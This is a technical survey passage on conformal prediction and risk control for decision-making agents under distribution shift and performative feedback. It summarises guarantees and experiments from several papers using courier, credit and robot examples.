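Conformal policy control makes the choice of policy itself the calibrated step. The agent starts with a safe policy π₀, whose true expected loss is at most α, and an optimised policy π₁ that may not be safe. The loss lies between 0 and a known bound B. A number β determines how far the agent may move from one policy towards the other:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a | x) and β × π₀(a | x).

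If the optimised policy gives an action more than β times the probability that the safe policy gives it, the agent lowers that probability to the limit, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, the safe policy might send 99% of parcels by van and 1% by drone, while the optimised policy sends 10% by van and 90% by drone.

| Cap β | Parcels sent by drone |
|---|---|
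| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 90 | 90% |

A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Because the rescaling comes after the cut, the drone does not become exactly β times as common.

The agent calibrates β on the safe policy's records.

1. Start with the smallest β on a grid, which gives the safe policy.
2. Weight each record by the ratio of π_β to the policy that produced it.
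3. Compute the weighted average loss, counting the unknown new case as a loss of B with the largest weight it could have.
4. If the result is at most α, move to the next larger β. Stop at the first failure and use the last β that passed.

This is the same search from cautious to bold that generalized conformal risk control uses, except that β changes the agent's behaviour instead of the loss.

Let the loss be 1 for a failed delivery and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.1. Suppose the 100 records contain one successful drone flight and 99 van deliveries, two of which failed. The search stops when drones carry about 9% of parcels. If every drone flight failed, the overall failure rate at that share would be about 11%, only slightly above α, so the one successful flight has barely raised the share the program can give to drones. The program can use drones more often mainly because the vans are reliable.

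Suppose the program has 1,000 records, made up of ten drone flights with two failures and 990 van deliveries with 20 failures. It can then raise the drone's share of deliveries to about 30%. The estimated overall failure rate is 7.3%, and the allowance for the new case uses up the rest of the 10% limit. Drones appear to fail 20% of the time. Because the limit applies to the average over all deliveries, customers who get the drone may face twice the permitted risk.

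This agent can still make progress, unlike the one whose set contained everything. At a 9% share, the next 100 deliveries add about nine drone flights, and the program can recalibrate on the larger set of records. It then has to weight each record by the policy that produced it, which again requires the sums over orders.

### What Theorem 4.6 promises

Prinster and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.6 that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

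α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how stable the choice of β is. It is a bound on the average relative change in β when one record takes the place of another. If swapping a record moves β by 5% on average, and α = 0.1 and B = 1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The guarantee therefore isn't quite the α that the user asked for, and with an unstable choice it can be much weaker.

In the example with 1,000 records, turning one of the two failed drone flights into a success would raise β from about 4 to about 9. But very few swaps involve a drone, so the average change is below 1%. If other datasets from the same source behaved similarly, the bound would be at most 0.109.

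The corresponding theorem for generalized conformal risk control also needed the loss to change smoothly with the setting. Whether it does depends on the world, and an agent usually can't check. Here the agent's own policy has to change smoothly with β, which the form of the cap ensures. A small percentage change in β changes the probability of any action by at most about the same percentage. The agent still can't observe ε directly, because ε is an average over datasets the agent never sees.

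When the actions are long sequences, such as proteins or sentences, there are too many for the agent to add up their probabilities and rescale, but it can use rejection sampling instead. It draws a sequence from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability βπ₀/π₁, or always if that ratio is above 1, and draws again after a rejection. The accepted sequences follow the capped policy. For small β the agent saves time by drawing from the safe policy instead. Because the cap is applied during sampling, the method works with an optimised policy that somebody else trained, and a user can change α later without retraining.

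### Tests of policy control

Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on active learning, using three datasets that covered robot arm movement, wing noise and medical care use. The agent picked the records for which its model's predictions were least certain. The researchers declared some records off limits, mainly unusual ones, so picking uncertain records tended to lead to violations. At α = 0.2, the method held the violation rate at the target while the model's error on test data fell. In some cases, that error was lower than without any control.

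The second test was a synthetic sequence-design puzzle meant to resemble the design of biological molecules. The agent had to find a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contained four hidden patterns of four symbols each, while avoiding sequences that the puzzle forbade. The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements that an earlier search had found. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on its own results. Without control, the share of forbidden sequences quickly rose above 80%. Control kept the share in line with the chosen α, and the designs still improved. Limits above α = 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts on forbidden sequences.

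A third test compared the method with a standard optimiser that learns the constraint as it goes, on a problem with two continuous variables. At α = 0.4, the capped version kept violations well below 40% at all three levels of randomness, while the standard optimiser went above 40%. The capped version's solutions were as good or better.

These results support the claim that caution need not reduce performance when a violation also wastes an attempt. They provide little evidence about an agent for which violations are rare and terrible. The researchers devised the constraints themselves, and the limits allowed violations in 20% to more than 60% of choices. With α = 0.001 and B = 1, the new case's share of the weight would have to be below 0.1% even if no record showed any loss. To make an action ten times as common, an agent would then need about 10,000 records.

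### A safe policy that already acts

The method needs a starting policy whose true expected loss is at most α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a mild requirement, because any existing policy will do if the user is willing to accept its risk, and a user who knows little can choose a large α. That is reasonable for protein design, but where failures are serious, the user needs evidence that the old policy is safe. If failures are rare, that evidence requires a very long record.

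The safe policy π₀ must also give some probability to every action the new policy might take, which is a harder condition to meet. The most natural safe policy for an agent with a unanimity rule is to keep the status quo every time, which gives every other action zero probability. β × π₀ is then also zero for those actions, however large β becomes, so the agent never takes them. Conformal policy control therefore can't introduce a new action, although it can make a rare one common. Somebody has to decide, on other grounds, that trying the new action occasionally is safe enough.

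The exact weights also become impractical to compute after a few rounds, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight of the new case from a sample. Theorem 4.6 applies to the exact weights, but the experiments used these approximate ones. The reported violation rates are therefore evidence that the approximation works in those tasks, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

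Knowing the action probabilities may not be enough when the old policy was a person who used unrecorded information. Suppose a human dispatcher sent drones only in calm weather and didn't record the weather. The firm may correctly work out that 1% of parcels went by drone, but all the recorded flights took place on calm days. If the program then uses the drone in any weather, the same recorded situation and action lead to different outcomes than before, and no weight based on the records can correct this. The problem does not arise if the old policy was a program that chose at random using only recorded information.

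Finally, the distribution of situations the agent faces must stay the same. The ratio of action probabilities corrects for changes in how the agent handles each job, but not for changes in the jobs it receives, such as a seasonal rush or customers sending different parcels once they notice the drones. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

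## When the shift is unknown

The courier firm can't compute weights for a snowstorm, a new kind of customer or a dispatcher's unrecorded habits, because it doesn't know how much more likely each case has become. It can still get two kinds of guarantee without weights. One limits the coverage it loses if the shift is small, and the other limits the fraction of misses over many rounds.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

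Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure a shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. Let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of the n + 1 scores in their actual order and their distribution after the new case and past case i trade places. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero. In general,

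coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

For split conformal prediction the proof is short.

1. Call a case large if its score is not among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores. At most a fraction α of the cases can be large, whatever the data.
2. The set misses only if the new case is large.
3. Trading places with case i changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. The new case is therefore large with at most dᵢ more probability than case i.
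4. Averaging over all n + 1 cases gives a miss probability of at most α plus the average of the dᵢ.

If the cases are independent and the score distributions of case i and the new case are a distance d apart, then dᵢ is at most 2d − d². In the first section, a snowy week doubled the spread of the courier firm's prediction errors and cut coverage from 90% to about 59%. The old and new score distributions are about 0.32 apart, so each dᵢ is at most 0.54. With 99 past cases, the bound guarantees only about 36% coverage.

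*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) proves a simpler bound. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, coverage falls by at most d. In this example, that guarantees 58% coverage, just below the true figure. The bound of Barber and colleagues is looser here, but it also holds when the data depend on each other or drift throughout the calibration period.

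Their method helps most with drift. It gives each past case a weight fixed in advance, such as 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before and so on, while the new case has a weight of 1. The average of the dᵢ in the bound then becomes a weighted average. Suppose deliveries are independent and their distribution drifts by a distance of at most 0.0001 from one to the next. With 999 past deliveries, ordinary conformal prediction could lose up to 10 percentage points of coverage, while the weighted version could lose at most 2. However, the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 999 to about 200.

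Barber and colleagues tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the transfers and the weighted version 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, which restores exchangeability, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

The weighted bound tightens slowly after a sudden change. If the last k cases are all from after the change, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300. Immediately after the change it is 100 points, so an agent that has just switched to an action it has never taken before learns nothing from the bound.

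The loss is also added to α rather than multiplying it, which matters for an agent that needs very few misses. A distance of 0.01 only lowers a 90% guarantee to 89%, but at α = 0.001 it raises the permitted miss rate from 0.1% to 1.1%.

The agent also can't easily find out what d is. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate total variation distance without knowing the probability densities. For classification, they derive a different bound that needs only unlabeled new inputs. The agent can compute the score of every possible label for an input, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores. The bound limits the loss averaged over all values of α, and they say it can be loose when nobody knows what kind of shift to expect.

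### Five models and a second hospital

A large shift can remove most of the coverage, as it did for five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained them on 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and used another 60 to set the conformal thresholds for 90% coverage. On 61 other patients from the same hospital, four models covered between 92% and 98% of the true labels, and the fifth covered 80%. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, all five covered between 21% and 25%.

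The sets gave little sign of trouble. The logistic regression model returned exactly one label for every Boston patient, so an agent that acts on single-member sets would have acted every time and been wrong for about three patients in four. The model's coverage was 23.7%, which equals the share of those patients who had the disease and is the same coverage it would have had by labelling everyone sick. Another model, XGBoost, returned an empty set for over half the patients.

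The study is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen. The Boston data are a public sample meant for testing software, with only 23 cases of the disease. The disease was also much rarer there than in Vellore, where 62.5% of patients had it. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled with typical Vellore values. Even so, the models should have done better, because the study defined the disease in Boston by a formula based on creatinine, which was one of the inputs. Their near-random rankings suggest that mismatched inputs caused much of the failure. Eniolade presents the result as a stress test, not an estimate of clinical performance.

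Someone who knew the Boston patients' true labels would have noticed the problem within a few cases. An agent that learns each outcome soon after predicting it can use those outcomes to correct its prediction sets.

### Adjusting the level after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make this correction with one line of arithmetic. In round t the agent builds its set at a working level αₜ instead of the target α. Once it sees the outcome, it updates the level:

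αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and so enlarges the next set. A hit raises the level by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates.

1. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every outcome. The next round must be a hit, so the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, the next round must be a miss, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
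2. After T rounds the level has changed by γ × (αT − number of misses) in total.
3. By line 1, this total can't be large, so the number of misses must stay close to αT.

Written out, the miss rate over T rounds differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 this is 181/T, or about 0.18 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 after 100,000.

The proof uses no probabilities, only the update rule and the fact that a full set can't miss. It therefore holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent picks to cause misses or one that the agent's own actions produce. The bound still holds if the courier program switches to cross-town jobs, changes its policy every day or drives its customers away. This is long-run coverage, which bounds the fraction of misses over many rounds but not the probability of a miss in any single round.

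The bound is also lopsided, which favours a cautious agent. The error can be as large as 0.18 only when there are too few misses. The level starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.105 before it reaches its floor, so misses can never exceed the expected number by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. After 1,000 rounds, there can be at most 121 misses.

A larger step size tightens this limit. With γ = 0.05 there can be at most 3 excess misses, but three misses in a row are then enough to make the set include everything, so an agent with a unanimity rule stops acting for several rounds. The level also varies more. Even with no shift and a perfect predictor, its standard deviation around 10% is about 1.5 percentage points at γ = 0.005 and 5 points at γ = 0.05.

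Gibbs and Candès tested the method with γ = 0.005 on forecasts of how much stock prices would swing, measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if each forecast had an independent 10% chance of missing. They saw the same contrast in forecasts of the 2020 US election vote in about 3,000 counties, reported from east to west. The fixed level lost coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone. The choice of score still affected the adaptive method, whose coverage moved much further from 90% when they didn't divide the stock errors by the predicted size of the swings.

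The method needs to see the outcome in every round, so the courier program can't make the update after it declines a job.

### Coverage without information

A forecaster can achieve 90% long-run coverage without data by giving the full set in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth, just as a ten-sided die was enough to achieve conditional coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" among its baselines to check that a method isn't judged successful on coverage alone.

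Because these sets are either full or empty, they don't help an agent with a unanimity rule tell a good action from a bad one.

Adaptive conformal inference can end up doing almost the same thing. Suppose the outcome always falls outside every set except the full one. Whenever the level is above zero, the agent misses, and the miss pushes the level below zero. The agent then outputs the full set for about nine rounds, until the level is above zero again. It meets its 90% target without ever producing a set that is both correct and informative.

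One remedy is to measure how far each threshold is from the actual error, as well as counting the misses. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a loss that adds α for each unit by which the threshold is too high and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too low. Suppose α is 0.1, every error is 10 minutes, and the trivial method sets a threshold of 20 in nine rounds and 0 in the tenth. Its loss is 1 in each of the nine rounds and 9 in the tenth, an average of 1.8, while a fixed threshold of 10 has zero loss. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold, so a method whose average regret shrinks to zero can't behave like the trivial one.

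Recent work has looked for stronger guarantees than one on the miss rate. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) aims for small sets as well as average coverage over time, since no guarantee for a single round is possible when the sequence can be anything. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that the usual kind of regret often has no direct connection to coverage, and instead evaluates a method by its coverage in each round, given the data so far. That is closer to what an agent needs, but it requires assumptions about how the data arise, which long-run coverage was meant to avoid.

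*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that enforcing the long-run guarantee can make good sets worse. Over 10,000 independent rounds with perfect 90% sets, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 never allows more than 21 excess misses, so it has to enlarge some sets that were already right. The paper finds a threshold at β = 1/2 when the coverage error over T rounds must shrink at least as fast as 1/T^β. For β below 1/2, enforcing the guarantee adds only a bounded amount of total disagreement with the ideal sets, but for β of 1/2 or more, the total grows at least in proportion to T^β. The bound of Gibbs and Candès shrinks like 1/T, so β = 1 and the disagreement per round does not shrink to zero.

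### Adjusting the decision itself

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to the agent's behaviour and drop the prediction set. A number λₜ sets how boldly the agent acts, and after each round the agent observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the tolerated average loss and η is the step size. Losses make the agent more cautious, and rounds without losses make it bolder.

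In place of the full set, the proof needs a safe setting. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decisions *eventually safe* if there is a value λ_safe such that, whenever λ stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε, whatever happens. Allowing K rounds matters for a robot that can't stop or turn instantly. λ then never falls below λ_safe − Kη, and summing the updates gives

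average loss after t rounds ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

provided that t is at least K and λ doesn't start more than one step below λ_safe.

Suppose the courier program accepts a job if the predicted time is at most λ minutes, and the loss is 1 for a late delivery and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0 it accepts nothing, so λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. If λ starts at 45, ε = 0.02 and η = 1, the number of late deliveries can exceed the tolerated 2% of job offers by at most 46, which allows at most 246 after 10,000 offers. Missing outcomes are not a problem here, because a declined job has a known loss of zero.

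The theorem says nothing about how much the agent achieves. A program that declined everything would satisfy it too.

One of their experiments applied the unanimity rule to a simulated stock trader. The trader had an interval for a stock's next return. It bought only if the whole interval was above zero, bet against the stock only if the whole interval was below zero, and otherwise did nothing. The controller adjusted the interval's width according to the money lost. Over 100 simulations of five years, it kept the yearly loss at its 25% limit even when the forecasts were slightly worse than useless. With better forecasts, it earned more than every other strategy except one that traded on every forecast and broke the loss limit. A trader that used adaptive conformal inference at 90% coverage lost much less than the limit but gave up potential gains.

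In another simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and the controller set the belt's speed. Over 1,000 runs, the controller kept the average share of failed grasps within the 5% target and did as well as a method that was given the best speed for that target in advance.

In the third test, a simulated robot moved through a crowd recorded on video. The controller adjusted the planner's penalty for being close to people, with the aim of keeping the robot's average distance to the nearest person at 2 metres or more.

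| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Avoids adaptive conformal sets (γ = 0.01) | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | 4.6 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | No |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | No |
| Most cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

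The controller with a large step size was faster than the planner that steered around prediction sets, because the controller ignored people who weren't in its way. The sets sometimes left the planner no free path, so it had to stand still, and people then walked into it.

But every planner in the table met the 2-metre target, including the one that ignored people, because time spent six metres from anybody offset the moment of collision. The test also used a single recording, in which the pedestrians couldn't react to the robot.

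*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the approach to robots that move among other agents and adds control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe region. Its guarantee from Conformal Decision Theory is also a limit on the average loss over time.

### When one miss may be the last

An agent that can't survive a miss needs a guarantee of no misses, but the only way to guarantee that for every sequence is to include every possible outcome in the set in every round. If the set leaves out an outcome in any round, some sequence contains that outcome in that round. Including everything is of little use, because a unanimity agent hardly ever acts when the set contains every outcome.

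Lowering the target miss rate doesn't avoid this. With α = 0.001, γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.001, adaptive conformal inference limits the number of misses to 0.001T + 1.2. This allows the agent at most one miss in its first 799 rounds, but that miss can come in the first round whose set excludes anything. When the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction at least makes a miss in any given round improbable.

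The update can also lead an agent towards disaster. Every hit shrinks the next set a little until misses appear, because the guarantee keeps the long-run miss rate from staying far below its target as well as far above it. A controller likewise finds the boundary of safe behavior by crossing it. In the courier example, 1,000 rounds without a late delivery raise the limit on predicted times by 20 minutes. If the danger is rare, a long quiet period leaves the agent least cautious just before the danger arrives.

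A designer can remove this last problem by capping λₜ or αₜ, for example at its starting value. The cap can only make the agent more cautious, and the upper limit on losses or misses still follows from summing the updates. Quiet rounds then no longer let the agent take extra risk, but the first disaster can still happen.

Feedback can prevent a disaster if smaller losses come first. In the robot test, getting close to a person raised the penalty for closeness. The robot moved away in time when η was at least 100, but reacted too slowly when η was 50. The theorem applies equally to both settings, so the evidence that feedback can prevent a disaster comes from the experiment. For small, repairable losses, a limit on the long-run average loss is often enough.

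### Detecting that exchangeability has failed

An agent can use ordinary conformal sets and watch for signs that exchangeability has failed, instead of correcting its sets every round. Barber and colleagues note that Vovk and others have used conformal methods to test exchangeability as data arrive, and that such tests can also detect sudden changes. The usual tool is a conformal test martingale, which tracks the wealth of a gambler betting against exchangeability.

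1. Compare each new score with all the earlier ones and compute its p-value, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Start with a capital of 1 and place a fair bet on each p-value. For example, double the capital if the p-value is at most 0.1, and otherwise multiply it by 8/9. The expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.
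3. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the Bayesian guarantee, this happens with probability at most 5% if the data are exchangeable, however long the agent watches.

When snow doubles the spread of the courier firm's errors, about 41% of p-values fall at or below 0.1. The capital then grows by about 24% per delivery on a typical path. Starting from 1, it reaches 20 after roughly 14 deliveries. By then, about six delivery times have fallen outside their sets. At the miss rates in the kidney study, the same bet would reach 20 after about six patients.

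Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, even the best bet on p-values below 0.1 needs about 245 cases. The gambler also tends to lose money before the shift. After 100 deliveries without snow, the capital in this example is typically about 0.03, so detecting the snow takes about 31 deliveries instead of 14. After 1,000 deliveries without snow, it takes about 185. Restarting the bet regularly keeps the delay short, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the 5% limit on false alarms no longer covers the agent's whole run.

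An alarm doesn't show whether the shift is harmful. The capital can grow because outcomes have become harder to predict or, if the bet is on large p-values, because they have become easier to predict. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a positive outcome alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. With chances of 51% and 49%, the pattern is unmistakable in a long enough record, but conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage.

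An agent that keeps the status quo after an alarm can limit further damage, but it may then stop seeing the outcomes it needs to decide when to start again. The alarm also cannot prevent a disaster that is itself the first sign of a shift.

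## When the environment reacts to the agent's rule

Customers respond to what the courier firm's program does, whereas a snowstorm happens regardless. Suppose the program accepts a job only if every delivery time in its conformal set is at most 50 minutes. Customers notice that it declines heavy parcels, so they start declaring lower weights. A parcel declared at 2 kg now often weighs 5 kg and takes longer than the 2 kg parcels in the records, so the sets more often fail to include the actual delivery time. When the firm recalibrates on new deliveries, the sets get wider and the program declines more jobs, which leads customers to change their declarations again.

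The set determines which jobs the program accepts, customers respond, and their response changes the delivery times the set has to cover. Reweighting the old cases doesn't help, because the same recorded situation and action now lead to different outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference still limits the long-run miss rate, but it enlarges the sets only after misses.

### Performative shift and stable predictors

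A performative shift is a change in the data distribution that the deployed predictor or policy causes. Juan Perdomo and co-authors introduced the usual way to model it in 2020. A map D takes each predictor f to the distribution D(f) of situations and outcomes that results from deploying f. A predictor f* is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower expected loss on D(f*), the distribution that f* produces, so retraining on data from D(f*) gives no reason to replace f*.

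Suppose the courier firm tells its couriers how long each delivery should take, and they slow down when they have more time. If the firm quotes θ minutes, the average delivery takes 20 + 0.5θ minutes. A quote of 30 leads to an average of 35, so the firm changes its quote to 35. The average then rises to 37.5, and the quotes keep rising until they settle at 40, which is the stable prediction because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. This isn't necessarily a good result for the firm, whose customers would prefer 30-minute deliveries. If couriers used up every extra minute, the average would be 20 + θ, and the quotes would rise forever.

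### Coverage at equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when conformal sets can cover the outcomes that occur at a stable predictor. They measure the strength of the feedback by a number L. The environment is L-sensitive if, for any two predictors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × (distance between f and g),

where TV is the total variation distance from the last section.

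One of the paper's examples is a bank that lends to applicants whose credit score is at least θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose getting a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by 0.3, and the density of scores is at most 2. Moving the cut-off by 0.05 then changes the decision for at most 2 × 0.05 = 10% of applicants. The distribution moves by at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is 0.6 times the change in the cut-off, so L = 0.6.

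Their transfer theorem shows how much coverage a bank can lose if it calibrates at a distance ε from the stable predictor instead of exactly at it.

1. The bank deploys its predictor and collects fresh calibration data afterwards. Split conformal prediction gives coverage of at least 1 − α on the distribution that this predictor produces.
2. That distribution is at most Lε away from the one at the stable predictor.
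3. As in the last section, coverage falls by at most this distance, so at the stable predictor it is at least 1 − α − Lε.

With L = 0.6, ε = 0.05 and a 90% target, coverage at the stable cut-off is at least 87%.

An agent that stops retraining doesn't need this theorem. If people respond only to the predictor, line 1 already gives the agent full coverage on the data its predictor produces, however strong the feedback. But under the unanimity rule, people also respond to the set, because it determines when the agent acts. The threshold is then part of the rule, and calibrating it changes the rule again. By the same argument as in line 3, this can reduce coverage by up to L times the size of the change.

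### Two worlds that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee both equilibrium coverage and an informative set in every L-sensitive environment if L is 1 or more. A set counts as informative if it ever leaves out an outcome. Their proof uses two environments whose equilibria are far apart but which are hard to distinguish whatever the agent predicts.

1. The outcome is yes or no, and θ is the predicted probability of yes. In the upward world, the true probability is always one point higher than the prediction, up to a maximum of 99%. In the downward world, it is one point lower, down to a minimum of 1%. In both worlds L = 1.
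2. The only stable prediction is 99% in the upward world and 1% in the downward world, because everywhere else the truth differs from the prediction.
3. If the agent predicts 50%, the true probability is 51% in one world and 49% in the other. For any prediction, the two worlds differ by at most two points.
4. At equilibrium with a 90% target, the only informative set that works in the upward world is {yes}. In the downward world it is {no}. The agent has to know which world it is in.
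5. For any number of cases the agent can collect, there is a gap smaller than one point that those cases are too few to reveal reliably. The equilibria then lie even further apart.

The result concerns the worst environment in a large class. In a particular environment with a fixed gap, the agent would learn which world it is in with enough data, but it can't know beforehand how much data it will need. Many environments with strong feedback may also be easy to predict.

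The proof also applies only at equilibrium. While the agent predicts 50%, {yes, no} is the only set with 90% coverage in either world, and ordinary calibration would produce it. An agent that follows the unanimity rule would then usually keep the status quo.

The same example shows why good probabilities are easier to achieve than informative sets. Any prediction between 1% and 99% is within one percentage point of the truth in both worlds, so the agent's probabilities are nearly right whichever prediction it settles on. Perdomo proved in 2025 that probabilities can always satisfy a demanding form of calibration under performative feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that this is compatible with their result, because an agent can give accurate probabilities without excluding any outcome from a set.

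### The cost of weaker feedback

When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but takes more data. If a courier's average time at a quote of θ minutes is 21 + 0.5θ instead of 20 + 0.5θ, the stable quote rises from 40 to 42, so an error of one minute becomes two. Stronger feedback magnifies errors more. Suppose the true probability of an outcome, given a prediction θ, is either 0.05 + 0.9θ or 0.06 + 0.9θ. The two formulas differ by one percentage point at every prediction, but their equilibria are 50% and 60%.

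In general, feedback multiplies a small error by 1/(1 − L). To end up with the same error as without feedback, the agent has to reduce the original error to 1 − L times its size. Since sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, this takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data.

| L | Data needed, relative to no feedback | With the more general method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 6.25 times | 16 times |
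| 0.7 | 11 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The middle column is for a method that retrains repeatedly on data from its latest predictor, averages the predictors from the later rounds, deploys that average and calibrates on fresh data. It requires a smooth and strongly convex loss (roughly, one with a single well-defined minimum). The right-hand column is for a simpler retraining method that doesn't need these conditions.

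Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that no method can improve on the 1/(1 − L)² rate if its sets leave something out with at least some minimum probability in every environment. But an agent that may return the full set when it is unsure can avoid the extra misses by acting less often.

L also depends on the scale used to measure the distance between predictors. If the bank scored applicants from 0 to 100, the same density would be at most 0.02 per point, L would be 0.006, and the factor would fall from 6.25 to about 1.01, although the feedback is the same. The relevant number is how far the retrained predictor moves when the deployed one moves by one unit. In the yes-or-no examples, the predictor is a probability, so that number equals L. For the bank, the factor of 6.25 shows how the formula works but can't be used to decide how much data to collect.

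The experiments support the predicted pattern. In one simulation, outcomes followed a bell curve whose centre moved with the prediction. Mahrous and Di Pietro repeated each setting 2,000 times to find the smallest sample that brought excess misses below 2 percentage points. The fitted line was 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 cases at L = 0 and about 1,290 at L = 0.7. This is roughly a sixfold increase, rather than the elevenfold increase that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because the constant 97 doesn't depend on feedback.

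In another simulation, L increased from 0.7 to 1.2. Near L = 1, coverage stayed close to the target only because the method returned the full set more and more often. A third test used real credit records with simulated manipulation by applicants. As the manipulation grew, the coverage of conformal sets based on the old records fell well below 90%. Retraining and fresh calibration kept coverage near 90%, but with wider intervals.

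### Keeping the risk down in every round

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected loss in every round, so it protects an agent that is still retraining, which coverage at equilibrium does not. It assumes, as in conformal risk control, that the loss never rises as the caution setting λ increases. It also assumes that a safe setting has zero loss, such as declining every job. The agent starts at that setting and lowers λ in steps.

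Let γ measure the feedback. If the agent changes λ by some amount, the distribution of losses moves by at most γ times that amount. (The measure is Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move.) The user picks a number τ larger than γ. In each round the agent collects data under its current setting and moves to the lowest λ for which

average loss at λ + c + τ × (current setting − λ) ≤ α,

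where c allows for sampling error. The last term allows for the response to the new setting. Since τ is larger than γ, that response can't raise the expected loss by more than the allowance, so the expected loss after the move is still at most α. This holds for all rounds together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the courier program starts at λ = 1, which declines everything, with α = 0.1, c = 0.02 and τ = 0.5. On the first data, the average loss at λ = 0.9 is 0.03. Adding c and an allowance of τ times the step size gives 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.10, which is within α, so the program moves to 0.9. Customers respond, and on the new data the average loss is 0.04 at 0.9 and 0.055 at 0.85. The total for 0.85 is 0.055 + 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.10, so the program moves again. It could not have gone straight from 1 to 0.85, because the larger step would have needed a larger allowance.

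The agent stops when its steps become small, and its final expected loss is then within a chosen distance of α. If that distance is 0.06, the example has at most 50 rounds. If c is computed with Hoeffding's inequality, one of the options Li and colleagues list, c = 0.02 requires about 8,600 cases per round at δ = 0.1.

Strong feedback slows this method but doesn't rule it out. If τ is 5 instead of 0.5, no step can be larger than 0.016, but each step still keeps the expected loss at or below α. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent never needs to find an equilibrium of retraining. It controls the loss under the setting it has deployed, and it can stay close to the safe starting setting. Conformal Policy Control also moves outward from a safe starting point but assumes that the environment doesn't react.

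Mahrous and Di Pietro write that controlling expected loss in this way doesn't extend to coverage. That seems too strong, since Li and colleagues' setup explicitly includes prediction sets with a loss of 1 for a miss, which makes the expected loss equal to the miss rate.

A more serious difficulty is that γ is usually unknown. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the problem to choose a high enough τ, but the guarantee no longer applies if the guess is too low. The agent also needs to know how cases would have turned out at bolder settings. The paper's test problem is predicting credit default, where a real bank that starts by lending to nobody sees no repayments, so it would need another source of data for its first step.

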